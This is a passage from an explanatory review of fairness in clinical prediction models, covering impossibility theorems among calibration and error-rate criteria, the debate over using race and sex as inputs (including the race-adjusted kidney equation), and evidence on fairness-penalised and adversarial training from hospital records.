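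This identity has an exception that the theorem on scores lacks. A test with no false positives has a PPV of 100% in every group, and its sensitivity can also be equal across groups, even if it misses half of the ill patients.

Demographic parity conflicts with the other criteria too. A model with 80% sensitivity and a 20% false positive rate in both groups flags 32% of the first group and 26% of the second. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that, when base rates differ, no useful score can satisfy any two of demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration, unless it is perfect. They also prove a limit for models that come close:

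|sensitivity − false positive rate| ≤ (gap in flagging rates + larger gap in error rates) / gap in base rates

In the example, the left side is 0.6. On the right, the gap in flagging rates is 0.06, the gap in error rates is 0 and the gap in base rates is 0.1, so the right side is also 0.6 and the model is exactly at the limit. A model that separated ill from healthy patients better while keeping error rates equal would have to flag the two groups even more unequally.

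### Keeping calibration and one kind of equality

In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) found that a calibrated score can equalise one measure of error between groups. This can be the average score of ill patients, the average score of healthy patients, or a weighted sum of the errors in both. Equalising two different measures while keeping the score calibrated requires perfect prediction.

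Achieving even one kind of equality can require making the model worse for one group. Suppose ill patients have an average score of 50% in the group with a base rate of 20%, and 40% in the group with a base rate of 10%. By the equation above, healthy patients' average scores are 12.5% and 6.7% respectively. If the developer can't improve the model for the second group, they can equalise the ill patients' average scores only by making the model worse for the first.

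Pleiss and colleagues do this by replacing the scores of randomly chosen patients with the group's base rate. In the example, a third of the first group would get a score of 20% regardless of their features. This lowers the average score of the group's ill patients to 40%, the same as in the other group. But it also raises the average for the group's healthy patients to 15%, which widens the gap between the two groups' healthy patients from 5.8 to 8.3 percentage points.

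This method is levelling down, and the patients who lose their information are chosen at random. Pleiss and colleagues call their own method unsatisfactory, but they prove that no other calibrated score would meet the constraint with fewer errors, provided the second group's model is the best available.

The method was tested on data from 906 adults, predicting who had a heart condition and comparing middle-aged people with older ones. With a missed case counted as three times as bad as a false alarm, the two groups' weighted error rates were already almost equal, so the method changed little. The groups still had different mixes of missed cases and false alarms. On the COMPAS data, withholding information could not equalise the false positive rates, because even a score with no information about individual white defendants would have had too low a rate.

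### How much unfairness has to remain

Kleinberg et al. and Pleiss et al. both proved approximate versions of their theorems. A score can nearly meet all the conditions only if it is nearly perfect or, in Kleinberg et al.'s version, if the base rates are nearly equal. The conflict therefore remains when the permitted gaps are close to zero, but the results are less informative about whether a hospital can keep every gap below, say, five percentage points.

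Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, calculated the total exactly. Their identity applies to a yes-or-no outcome, two groups and a score that is calibrated over the whole population, though not necessarily within each group:

weighted gap among the ill + weighted gap among the healthy + weighted miscalibration within groups = average squared error × (share of the ill who belong to the first group − share of the healthy who do)

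The gaps are differences in average score. Each weight is larger when more people have that outcome and when both groups are well represented among them.

In the example with average scores of 50% and 40% for ill patients, suppose the two groups are the same size. The first group then contains 67% of the ill and 47% of the healthy, a difference of 0.196. The average squared error is 0.08, so the right side is about 0.016. The gap of 10 points among the ill contributes 0.003, and the gap of 5.8 points among the healthy contributes 0.012. Randomly withholding scores to close one gap raises the squared error to 0.09 and the total to 0.018, an increase of an eighth.

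Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness go together, because a more accurate model has less unfairness to distribute. Their experiments on the COMPAS data support this, since methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another and also increased the total.

The total is a poor measure of harm, though. A gap among the ill gets little weight simply because most people are healthy. Gaps in opposite directions also cancel, so a small total could result from two large gaps.

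The identity also has a version for continuous outcomes, such as kidney function. For these outcomes, the conflict can disappear even when predictions are imperfect and group averages differ. Elzayn and Goldin construct an example in which the model can identify only which half of the scale each person's outcome falls in, and the groups differ only in how many members they have in each half. Real patient groups are unlikely to differ only in this way. Elzayn and Goldin also prove that the conflict returns if the groups' shares rise or fall steadily along the scale and the predictions do not exaggerate differences in the outcome.

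### Two broader theorems

Two other results from 2026 sound more sweeping than the earlier theorems, but they concern different questions.

In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Matsui Smola and Smola consider fairness criteria that compare two groups by the average of some function of the patients' features, such as the model's decision to flag them. They prove that if the groups' features are distributed differently, a model can pass any finite list of such criteria and still fail another one, even when the base rates are equal.

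The proof represents the difference between the groups as a vector in a space with infinitely many dimensions, and each criterion as a direction in that space. A model passes a criterion when the vector has no component in that direction. A finite list of criteria can't cover every direction, so if a model passes them all and the vector isn't zero, the vector must have a component in a direction that the list leaves out.

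However, the criterion the model fails may have nothing to do with fairness. A difference in average height between men and women would count as a failure, because height is a function of the patients' features. Still, the theorem shows that a hospital cannot assume a model that passes every check on its list would pass one that isn't on it.

Matsui Smola and Smola also recover an approximate version of the theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues. If a calibrated score satisfies the best m criteria for equalized odds, the average distance between score and outcome in each group is at most

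1 / (√(m + 1) × gap in base rates)

This limit is weak when the base rates are 20% and 10%. Giving everyone in the first group a score of 20% already achieves an average distance of 0.32, and the limit falls below 0.32 only after nearly 1,000 criteria.

*No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) uses a single fairness measure instead of comparing criteria. The measure is the ratio of the average loss from errors outside a group to the average loss inside it. The paper gives three reasons why making these losses equal can conflict with keeping overall loss low. The reasons roughly match noise, variance and bias, the three parts into which Chen and colleagues split a group's error.

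The noise result assumes that even the best possible rule makes some errors in the group. Suppose the lowest achievable error rate is 20% in a group that makes up a tenth of patients, and 5% for everyone else. The best overall error rate is then 6.5%. Making the two groups' error rates equal would raise the overall rate to at least 20%, and all the additional errors would be among the other patients. A similar result holds when the data allow accurate predictions but the chosen type of model is too simple to make them for one group.

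The result on limited data is less convincing as a theorem about fairness. It assumes that a perfect rule exists, considers the worst possible disease for each learning method, and does not require similar patients to have similar outcomes. Under these conditions, the expected cost ratio is at least 1/4, which does not rule out equal costs (a ratio of 1).

### Separating scores from decisions

The theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues applies calibration and equal average scores to the same number. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, instead require the score to be calibrated and the decisions based on it to have equal error rates. A model can meet both requirements with a single threshold for everyone if, in each group, the PPV is at least as high as the threshold and the share of unflagged patients who are ill is below it.

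The model with 80% sensitivity and a 20% false positive rate in both groups is an example. In the first group, 50% of flagged patients and 5.9% of unflagged patients are ill. In the second, the figures are 31% and 2.7%. The developer can score each patient with the percentage for their group and flag status. These scores are calibrated by construction. Any threshold between 5.9% and 31% flags the same patients as before, so a doctor who treats everyone above 10% will have equal error rates in the two groups.

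This reply is correct, and it matters for medicine, where doctors often act at a fixed threshold. But the four scores discard most of the model's information about individuals. An unflagged patient in the first group whose features imply a 12% risk now has a score of 5.9%, and the doctor does not treat them. Reich and Vijaykumar offer an algorithm that searches for the most accurate score meeting both requirements, but they acknowledge that equalizing error rates generally means changing some decisions that would otherwise have been best. PPV still differs between the groups, as Chouldechova's identity requires.

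The method needs features that are informative enough in both groups, and more informative features make the requirements easier to meet. Reich and Vijaykumar tested it on lending data and on COMPAS, where it removed the differences in error rates while keeping the scores calibrated.

### Accepting small gaps

Another reply is that fairness doesn't require exact equality. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, 2023) argues that, with a small margin of error, many models can have similar sensitivity, false positive rates and PPV across groups, even when prevalence differs moderately. Chouldechova had noticed something similar in the COMPAS data, where allowing PPV to differ by 5 percentage points made a wide range of error rates possible.

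How much it helps to tolerate small gaps between groups depends on the disease. Suppose a disease affects 2% of one group and 1% of another, and a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a PPV of 25% in both. By Chouldechova's identity, the false positive rates are 4.9% and 2.4%. A hospital that tolerated gaps of up to five percentage points would consider this model fair on all three measures. But a healthy person in the first group is about twice as likely to get a false alarm, so a hospital that looked at the ratio of the two rates would consider it unfair.

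For more common diseases, the criteria may still conflict even if each allows a small difference between groups. Suppose a disease affects 20% of one group and 10% of another, and the model has 80% sensitivity and a 20% false positive rate in the first group. Even if the second group could have 85% sensitivity and a 15% false positive rate, the positive predictive value would be 50% in the first group and 39% in the second.

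### When people respond to the rule

The theorems treat base rates as fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) considers settings where people change their behaviour because they know an algorithm will classify them. In its model, each person decides whether to comply with a rule, such as paying tax in full, by weighing the burden of complying against a better chance of a favourable decision.

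The authority first adds randomness to its decisions until sensitivity and false positive rates are equal in both groups. It then adjusts the rewards and penalties for each group until the same share of each group complies, which makes the base rates equal and removes the conflict. The same decision then usually has different consequences for different groups, such as a larger fine for one of them. Identical consequences can work only if, at some level of burden, the same share of each group would find it worthwhile to comply.

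Penn and Patty's argument does not cover medical diagnoses, which they exclude because patients cannot choose whether to have a disease in response to the incentives that a classification creates. The argument may apply better to models of patients' behaviour, such as whether they will miss an appointment. Prevention could also bring a disease's base rates closer together across groups, which would ease the conflict between fairness criteria, but that requires making people healthier, not just changing how a model classifies them.

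### Do unequal error rates mean unfair treatment?

When a model cannot satisfy every fairness criterion, someone has to choose which ones it should satisfy. A common objection to using error rates, made prominently by Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues, is that these rates depend on how risk is distributed within a group as well as on how the model treats its members.

To see the problem, suppose a model knows every patient's exact risk, which is either 30% or 5%, and flags everyone above 10%.

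| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at 30% risk, all flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Patients at 5% risk, none flagged | 500 | 800 |
| Ill patients | 175 | 100 |
| Sensitivity | 86% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 42% | 16% |

The model treats two patients with the same risk identically, whatever their group, but it fails equalized odds badly. To raise the second group's sensitivity to 86%, the hospital would have to flag about 510 patients at 5% risk in that group but none at 5% risk in the first. To lower the first group's sensitivity to 60% instead, it would have to withhold care from 150 of that group's patients at 30% risk.

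Sensitivity and false positive rates can differ even between groups with the same base rate. If everyone in a third group had a risk of 17.5%, that group would have the same base rate as the first, but the model would flag all of its members, so its sensitivity and false positive rate would both be 100%.

In 2021 the philosopher Brian Hedden defended calibration with a similar imaginary case. People in two rooms each have a coin marked with its exact chance of landing heads, and an algorithm predicts heads whenever that chance is above one half. The algorithm seems perfectly fair. But if the rooms contain different mixtures of coins, it can violate every standard group criterion that Hedden considers except calibration within groups. Hedden concludes that fairness requires none of the others.

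One answer is that a patient's exact risk is unknown. A model estimates it from other patients and from the features the hospital recorded, which may be less informative for one group. The second group's low sensitivity in the table might reflect a healthier population, or it might mean that the hospital never measured something that would have identified more of that group's ill patients, and the scores would be calibrated in either case.

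A bad model can also easily be calibrated. A model that gave everyone in the second group a score of 10% would be calibrated, as is the method of Pleiss and colleagues, which discards a third of one group's scores at random. Calibration is therefore clearly not sufficient for fairness, though it may be necessary.

One argument for equal error rates, as Elzayn and Goldin describe it, is that people should be treated alike if they are alike in the relevant respect, which here means having the same outcome. On this view, an ill patient's claim to be identified doesn't depend on how many others in the group are ill. But nobody knows who is ill when the doctor makes the decision. The doctor can act only on risk, and two patients with the same outcome may have had very different risks.

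Hedden's argument seems to show that unequal error rates are not unfair in themselves. They could still be evidence of unfairness, and in medicine they are often a good reason to look for missing features or wrong labels. Forcing the rates to be equal, however, can mean giving different care to patients with the same risk.

### A blood test and an operation

The choice of criterion also depends on what happens to the patients the model flags. Chouldechova points out that a flag can lead to a penalty or a benefit, but her analysis of harm covers only penalties. In a hospital, a flag usually leads to an offer of care, but that care may be harmful.

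The model discussed earlier has 80% sensitivity and a 20% false positive rate in both groups, whose base rates are 20% and 10%. If a flag leads to a cheap blood test for a treatable disease, the main harm is a missed case. Equal sensitivity means that ill patients in both groups have the same chance of being found. The PPV is lower in the second group (31% compared with 50%), so that group has more needless blood tests for each case found, which may be acceptable.

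The same difference in PPV is much more serious if a flag instead leads directly to a dangerous operation, because 69% of operations in the second group would be unnecessary, compared with 50% in the first. A surgeon would want a flag to mean the same thing in both groups, and would need calibrated risks to decide whether each patient's expected benefit outweighs the danger. Equalizing sensitivity would be a poor reason to operate on people at low risk.

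Calibration is still useful in deciding who gets the blood test, because even a harmless test isn't worthwhile when a patient's risk of disease is low enough. But the hospital can set a low threshold for the test, which raises sensitivity in every group. An expensive or risky treatment requires a higher threshold, so the model will miss more ill patients, and the conflict over whom it misses becomes harder to avoid. The theorems don't determine how many needless operations are acceptable to avoid one missed case.

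### If the recorded base rates are wrong

These theorems apply to whatever labels the developer uses, and the base rates in health records can be wrong. Chouldechova raises the same problem for COMPAS, because the police never identify many offenders, and the share they catch may differ between groups.

In the earlier example of missed diagnoses, 20% of each group was ill, but the recorded base rates were 16% and 8%. Because the true base rates are equal, a model can have equal sensitivity, false positive rates and PPV in both groups. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80%, a false positive rate of 20% and a PPV of 50% in each group, and that within each group, doctors were equally likely to have recorded the illness in the ill patients it flags and the ill patients it misses. Measured against the records, its PPV would be 40% in the first group and 20% in the second, and its false positive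 rates would be 23% and 28%.

The conflict in these figures comes entirely from missed diagnoses, which make the recorded base rates differ. The impossibility theorems do hold for the recorded labels, so a developer might mistakenly blame them for the conflict. Adjusting the model to equalize recorded PPV would make it treat equally ill people differently. Missed diagnoses can also hide a conflict: if doctors miss more cases in the group with more disease, the recorded base rates may match, and a model can satisfy every criterion on the recorded labels while failing some of them on patients' true disease status.

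## Should a model use a patient's race or sex?

The obvious way to stop a model from treating groups differently is to remove race and sex from its inputs. That often fails. The commercial algorithm that predicted patients' costs did not use race, and it still underestimated Black patients' need for care. A model without the group attribute A averages over whatever differences exist between the groups. For a patient with features x,

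P(ill | x) = Σ P(ill | x, A = a) × P(A = a | x), summed over the groups a

Suppose patients with the same features have an 8% risk in one group and a 4% risk in another, and a fifth of these patients belong to the first group. A model that does not use group membership gives them all a risk of 4.8%. If doctors treat only patients whose predicted risk is above 5%, they will treat none of these patients, including those whose risk is 8%.

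Suppose the developer adds postcodes, and 95% of these patients belong to the first group in some areas and to the second group in the others. The predictions become 7.8% in the first set of areas and 4.2% in the second, almost the same as if the model had used the group itself. So leaving out the attribute changes little when other features reveal it, but makes predictions less accurate for both groups when they don't.

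### What other features reveal

Even basic measurements carry information about race. *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) matched 844 Black and 844 White intensive-care patients on age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness. A model given only heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation predicted recorded race with an AUROC of 0.74. Much of the information came from the pulse oximeter. A model given oximeter readings, heart rate and breathing rate had an AUROC of 0.72, which fell to 0.60 when oxygen values from an arterial line replaced the oximeter's. This fits the evidence that oximeters read higher on darker skin.

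Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. The AUROC on images from other hospitals was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms. Radiologists generally believe that they themselves cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray.

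The researchers then tested possible explanations. Body-mass index alone gave an AUROC of 0.55, and diagnoses gave at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body size together reached only 0.65. Removing bone density information made little difference, and a ninth of the image usually worked almost as well as the whole.

Later work partly explains how models can predict race from X-rays. *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray* (Burns, Zaiman and colleagues, 2023) examined whether the shades of grey reveal race regardless of anatomy. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) reports that a count of how many pixels have each shade is enough to predict race, and cites evidence that technical settings, such as the angle of the X-ray, contribute a great deal.

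A network may also predict race by recognising something else that differs between the groups. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) studied heart ultrasound videos, where networks recognised sex well but race poorly. When the training data had the same proportion of men in each racial category, the AUROC for race was 0.57. As the researchers made one category increasingly male and the other increasingly female, the AUROC for race rose towards 0.84, the figure for recognising sex. Gichoya and colleagues found that age and sex predicted race poorly in the X-ray data, so those two factors cannot explain the X-ray results.

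A network that can learn to recognise race does not necessarily use race to diagnose disease. Sutariya and Petersen trained a network to detect disease in chest X-rays, froze it, and trained a second classifier to predict race from the features it had learned. The second classifier's AUROC was 0.64, far lower than that of networks trained to recognise race. They cite earlier work that found about as much racial information in a network trained on ordinary photographs, which suggests that disease detectors learn little, if anything, about race.

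Larger models may differ. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) found that a general-purpose X-ray model encoded race far better than radiologists could detect it, and missed disease more often in Black patients. These findings do not prove that encoding race caused the additional missed diagnoses.

Attempts to remove the information have had limited success. When Sutariya and Petersen cropped images to the lungs, the AUROC for predicting race fell from 0.62 to 0.59 on another hospital's images, but did not fall on images from the hospital that supplied the training data. In *Drop the shortcuts*, Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) rotated, stretched and warped the training images. The resulting models encoded less about race, and the difference in error rates between racial groups shrank by about 5%.

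### When the same answer means different things

Knowing a patient's group can improve a prediction when the same entry in a record means different things in different groups. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) examined this for colorectal cancer in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*. A family history of the disease raises risk, but a record of "no family history" is less reassuring if the doctor did not ask or the patient did not know.

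The data came from a study of 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74 in the southeastern United States, of whom 69% were Black and 31% White. Over ten years, 1.5% of Black participants had colorectal cancer, compared with 1.3% of White participants. Yet fewer Black participants reported a family history (5.9% against 8.4%), and more answered "don't know" (7.2% against 4.4%).

The researchers fitted two models using age, sex, family history, past screening and habits such as smoking. In the first, which did not use race, a reported family history multiplied everyone's odds of cancer by 1.26. The second added race and let the effect of family history differ by race. In that model, a reported family history multiplied the odds by 1.80 for White participants and by only 1.02 for Black participants. Among people who reported no family history, Black participants had 1.38 times the odds of White participants.

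The model without race underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White participants. Adding race improved calibration for both groups and raised the Black share of the half of the sample with the highest predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4%. Leaving race out could therefore mean offering screening to fewer Black patients. Adding race hardly improved how well the model ranked participants by risk, with the AUROC for Black participants rising from 0.608 to 0.611.

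It is less clear why family history predicted so little among Black participants. Zink and colleagues attribute much of the difference to underreporting, but missed family histories alone could hardly have such a large effect. If a family history multiplied risk by 1.8 in both groups, and 10% of Black participants had one but only 5.9% reported it, about 4% of those who reported none would have one. That would lower the measured ratio only from 1.8 to 1.74. False reports, such as naming the wrong type of cancer, would weaken the link much more. The researchers acknowledge that other kinds of misreporting may contribute. The race term improves the prediction whatever the cause, but if the cause is unknown, nobody can tell when the term is out of date.

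### When a group does worse

Adding an attribute can also make predictions worse for some of the people who supply it. In *When Personalization Harms Performance*, Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022) propose two conditions for using an attribute. Each group should get predictions at least as good as those from a model trained without the attribute, and at least as good as those it would get by claiming to belong to another group.

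Standard training guarantees neither, because it minimises the average error over everyone. They give an invented example with 101 patients.

| | Ill | Not ill | Errors without age and sex | Errors with age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | 0 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Young men | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Older women | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Older men | 0 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 50 | 51 | 50 | 24 |

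The model adds one amount to the score for being young and another for being female. The first has to be large enough to flag the young men and the second large enough to flag the older women, so young women, who get both, are flagged as well. Using age and sex halves the errors, but all the remaining ones fall on young women, who had none before. A separate term for each combination of age and sex would solve this, but it requires enough patients in every combination.

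Suriyakumar and colleagues then tested models on six clinical datasets, with groups defined by age and either sex or HIV status. In four of the six, standard logistic regression gave at least one group a significantly higher error rate than these conditions allow. Some of these results may be due to chance, since the researchers used a 10% significance level and one dataset had only 181 patients.

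They also examined the effect of race in a model that predicted death among 2,066 intensive-care patients on dialysis for acute kidney injury. Adding race and sex lowered the overall error rate by 1.4 percentage points but raised it by 2.7 points for Black men and by 1.9 points for men who were neither Black nor White. Men in the latter group would have had a lower error rate if they had misreported their race. A hospital could use the model without race and sex for these two groups and the model with them for everyone else.

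### The kidney equation

The best-known race adjustment in medicine concerned kidney function. Laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys filter out of the blood. In 1999, researchers modified an equation for this estimate to adjust Black patients' results. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026), they relied on studies with few Black patients and a false theory about creatinine. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (2025) reports that the adjustment raised estimated kidney function by about 16% and was based on a conjecture that Black Americans have more muscle, which produces creatinine. The equation applied the same multiplier to every Black patient, regardless of muscle mass.

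The race adjustment affected who could get a transplant. According to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* (2024), American patients can start building up waiting time once their estimated kidney function falls to about 20 (in millilitres per minute, scaled to a standard body size). A Black patient with an unadjusted estimate of 18 would have had an adjusted estimate of 20.9, and would not have qualified until the unadjusted estimate fell to about 17.

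In 2021, national guidelines replaced the equation with one that does not use race, and in 2022 the American transplant network required the new equation for new listings. This did not help Black patients already on the list, so in 2023 the network told hospitals to search old records for those who would have qualified earlier and credit them with the lost time.

Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues studied the policy's results (summarised in HealthDay, 2026). By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received credit, with a median of 1.7 years. When the policy began, the transplant rate among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings, then slowly declined. Black candidates made up 31% of the total, so with a fixed supply of kidneys, this gain would have lowered the rate among other candidates by about 2.4 per 1,000 listings. But the overall transplant rate grew during the study, and the rate among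 other candidates did not change significantly. The comparison with other candidates makes it more likely that the policy caused the rise, though hospitals did not adopt it at random.

Fewer than one in three Black candidates received credit, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. Some had not learned that they had kidney disease until their kidneys failed. Others may have qualified but been unable to prove it. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (2026) reports that 104 of the 274 Black patients eligible for an adjustment at one hospital lacked the necessary laboratory results. Correcting the old equation's effects therefore depended on the same incomplete records that make it hard to build prediction models.

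The new equation's errors also differ by race. When Lesley Inker and colleagues introduced it in 2021, they compared both equations with direct measurements of kidney function. The old equation overestimated function by a median of 3.7 units in Black patients and 0.5 in others. The new one underestimated it by 3.6 units in Black patients and overestimated it by 3.9 in others. Removing race ended a delay in care for Black patients, but adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, improved accuracy more and made the groups' errors more alike.

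### Hearts and lungs

By contrast, the Pooled Cohort Equations for heart disease estimated a higher risk for Black patients than for other patients with otherwise equivalent risk factors, which may have led doctors to prescribe Black patients too many statins, according to KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making*. Their successor, PREVENT, leaves out race but still uses sex. Whether this change helps Black patients depends on whether the extra risk was real. If it was, some who would benefit from a statin may no longer qualify.

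To test lung function, a clinic compares how much air a patient can blow out with the amount expected of a healthy non-smoker of the same age, sex and height, and often the same race. Suppose a Black patient blows out 2.6 litres. If the expected amount is 3.4 litres without race and 3.0 litres with it, the patient reaches 76% of the first amount and 87% of the second. A clinic that investigates anyone below 80% would miss the patient if it used race. If pollution or poverty had damaged the lungs of the people whose data researchers used to set the lower amount, a clinic using it would treat that damage as normal.

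A lower result can also harm a patient, because a surgeon may decide that the patient's lungs are too weak for an operation. Removing race from the standard would help some Black patients get a diagnosis but might prevent others from getting surgery.

KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that more specialties and institutions are giving up tools that use race. McGovern's *From Equation to Equity* (2026) notes that progress is uneven, even for the kidney equation. Twelve health systems around Philadelphia agreed to stop using race adjustments in four algorithms, and AONL's *Health systems remove race from clinical algorithms* reports that 721 patients moved onto or up the kidney transplant list after the change.

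In New York, eight institutions in a city-backed coalition chose to revise their lung tests, but five of them were still planning the change in 2024, according to the Digital Medicine Society. Others chose to revise a calculator that estimates the chance of a vaginal birth after a caesarean. They found that their clinicians seldom used it, but race often influenced how those clinicians counselled patients anyway.

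### What each side has to assume

The decision-theoretic argument for using race or sex is that a doctor who knows a patient's group can always ignore it, so the best rule that uses the group cannot have worse expected results than the best rule that doesn't. This is true within each group as well as overall. In the earlier example, the model without the attribute left people with an 8% risk untreated, although the treatment threshold was 5%. By the net benefit formula, treating them would have been worth 32 correct treatments per 1,000 patients.

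This argument assumes that the label is equally accurate in every group, that the model estimates each group's risk well, and that only the results of decisions matter. The second assumption was false in the dialysis example.

The gain from using race or sex may also be small. Either attribute changes a decision only if it moves a patient's predicted risk across the treatment threshold, and most such patients are close to the threshold, where treating and not treating are about equally good. Suppose the threshold is 5% and a model without race predicts a 4.5% risk for people whose true risk is 5.5%. Treating 1,000 of them would have a net benefit equal to only about 5 correct treatments.

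The revised calculator for urinary infections in children shows that many decisions can change with little effect on the average outcome. Anderson and colleagues found that replacing race with the duration of fever and a history of infection changed the advice on taking a urine sample for 77 of 292 children. Among Black children, 27 gained a recommendation for a catheter and 7 lost one; among the other children, 8 gained one and 35 lost one.

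The argument against using race is strongest when the labels are wrong. In the earlier example of missed diagnoses, where both groups have a true rate of 20%, a model that uses group membership predicts 16% for one group and 8% for the other. If the groups are the same size and the other features don't reveal group membership, a model without it predicts 12% for everyone, which is too low but at least equal across groups. Zink and colleagues accept that race adjustments may fail when the label is biased. Whether using the attribute helps or harms therefore depends partly on whether the poorly recorded item is a feature or the label, and it is often impossible to tell which from the record alone.

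Other objections do not depend on the labels. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (2023) describes the concern that using race judges individuals by their group's average and makes a social category look like a biological one. It also describes the opposing concern that leaving race out could make predictions less accurate for everyone, especially minority patients. Suriyakumar and colleagues add that a race term can draw attention away from the causes of a difference in health by attributing it to something nobody can change. They would include race only where there is evidence that it helps, but would still collect it to check how well a model works for each group.

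Sex raises the same questions, though its link to the outcome is often better understood. Muscle mass differs on average between men and women, and the new kidney equation still uses sex. But among UK Biobank participants with reduced kidney function, women were less likely than men to have it recorded. If a model trained on those records uses sex, it could underestimate how common kidney disease is in women.

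Where possible, developers can replace race or sex with whatever it stands for, as with cystatin C or the duration of a fever. An interim version of the infection calculator instead kept race but alerted the doctor whenever race had determined the recommendation.

The law allows a model to use or omit race and sex, within limits. In the United States, a 2024 federal rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids health providers that receive federal money from discriminating through decision tools. The rule does not ban race or sex as an input, but providers must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use them and to reduce the risk of discrimination. Providers may also compare a model's results by race and sex. European data protection law treats data on ethnic origin and health, but not sex, as sensitive, so a developer needs a specific legal ground, such as explicit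 consent, to use it. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, allows developers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias if other data would not be enough. They must follow safeguards, which include deleting the data afterwards.

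## Does training a model to be fair help patients?

Developers can try to make a model fairer by changing how they fit it or adjusting its scores afterwards, instead of changing its inputs. Most of these methods bring groups closer together on the chosen fairness criterion, but sometimes only by making the model worse for the groups it had worked better for. A series of studies led by Stephen Pfohl at Stanford University provides much of the evidence from hospital records, and it found few benefits. The best results so far come from recalibration, which corrects each group's predicted risks after training.

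### Adding a penalty to the loss

Fairness-constrained training adds a term to the quantity that standard training minimises:

average loss + λ × R

R measures how far the model departs from a fairness criterion, and λ sets how much that departure counts. If λ is 0, this is standard training. A simple version of R for equal opportunity compares the scores of each group's ill patients with those of all ill patients:

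R = Σ (average score of ill patients in group a − average score of all ill patients)², summed over the groups

Suppose two groups have equally many ill patients, whose average score is 50% in one group and 40% in the other. The average across all ill patients is 45%, so R is 0.05² + 0.05², or 0.005. If λ is 10, the penalty adds 0.05 to the loss. That is a large addition for a model that predicts deaths in hospital, because its average loss might be 0.09.

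Training then changes the model in small steps that lower the total. Raising the scores of the second group's ill patients would lower R, and would help those patients if the features separate them from healthy ones. If the features don't, it is easier to lower R by reducing the first group's scores or pulling everyone's scores together. R would be 0 if every patient got the same score.

Pfohl and colleagues tested penalties on records of 198,644 patients from Stanford's hospitals, 26,170 from the intensive-care database MIMIC-III and about 8.1 million from American insurance claims. The models predicted outcomes such as death, a long stay and readmission within 30 days. The researchers combined the databases and outcomes with groups defined by age, sex or race to get 25 settings. In each, they tried six penalties, two each for demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, at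 ten values of λ from 0.001 to 10.

The penalties usually narrowed the gap they targeted. But as λ rose, with few exceptions, the penalties for equal opportunity and equalized odds made predictions steadily worse for every group, and calibration within groups generally worsened too. In one readmission model, a strong penalty reduced a measure of the differences between age groups' scores from 0.041 to 0.001, but AUROC fell sharply in every age group.

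A fairness penalty can widen the gap it is meant to reduce. In a readmission model, a penalty for equal opportunity between men and women raised the measured gap from 0.0056 to 0.0069 at the highest λ. This did little harm, since both values correspond to less than one percentage point of predicted risk.

In a more encouraging exception, a penalty for demographic parity raised the readmission model's AUROC for Black patients from 0.66 to 0.69. The standard model had performed worst for Black patients, compared with AUROCs of 0.71 for White patients and 0.78 for Asian patients. However, the test data included only about 45 readmissions among Black patients. The full Stanford dataset had 7,813 Black patients, of whom 5.8% were readmitted, and the researchers kept a tenth of the data for testing.

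Some of the losses follow from the conflict between fairness criteria, because the standard models were already fairly well calibrated in each group. The choice of method may also have contributed. Pfohl and colleagues point out that penalties could exaggerate the losses compared with methods that explicitly limit the gap.

### Training against a second network

Adversarial training replaces the fixed formula for R with a second neural network, called the adversary. Pfohl, Coulet and colleagues (2019), in *Creating Fair Models of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease*, used it to predict heart attacks and strokes. The adversary receives a patient's risk score and true label, and predicts the patient's group. Training alternates between two steps:

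1. Adjust the adversary to minimise its own loss, so that it predicts the group as well as it can.
2. Adjust the risk model to minimise its prediction loss − λ × the adversary's loss.

Because of the minus sign, the second step favours scores that carry little information about the group. If the score doesn't help the adversary at all, then ill patients have the same distribution of scores in every group, as do healthy patients. The model then satisfies equalized odds at every threshold.

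The data covered 250,509 Stanford patients aged 40 or over, of whom 3,388 later had a diagnosis code for a heart attack, stroke or fatal heart disease. The researchers trained one standard model and three adversarial models, one each for race, sex and age. The table gives each result before and after adversarial training. "Spread" is the standard deviation of an error rate across groups, divided by its mean.

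| Groups | Overall AUROC | Spread in share of cases missed | Spread in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.773 → 0.742 | 0.27 → 0.04 | 0.45 → 0.56 |
| Sex | 0.773 → 0.743 | 0.12 → 0.01 | 0.48 → 0.23 |
| Age | 0.773 → 0.694 | 0.35 → 0.04 | 0.93 → 0.52 |

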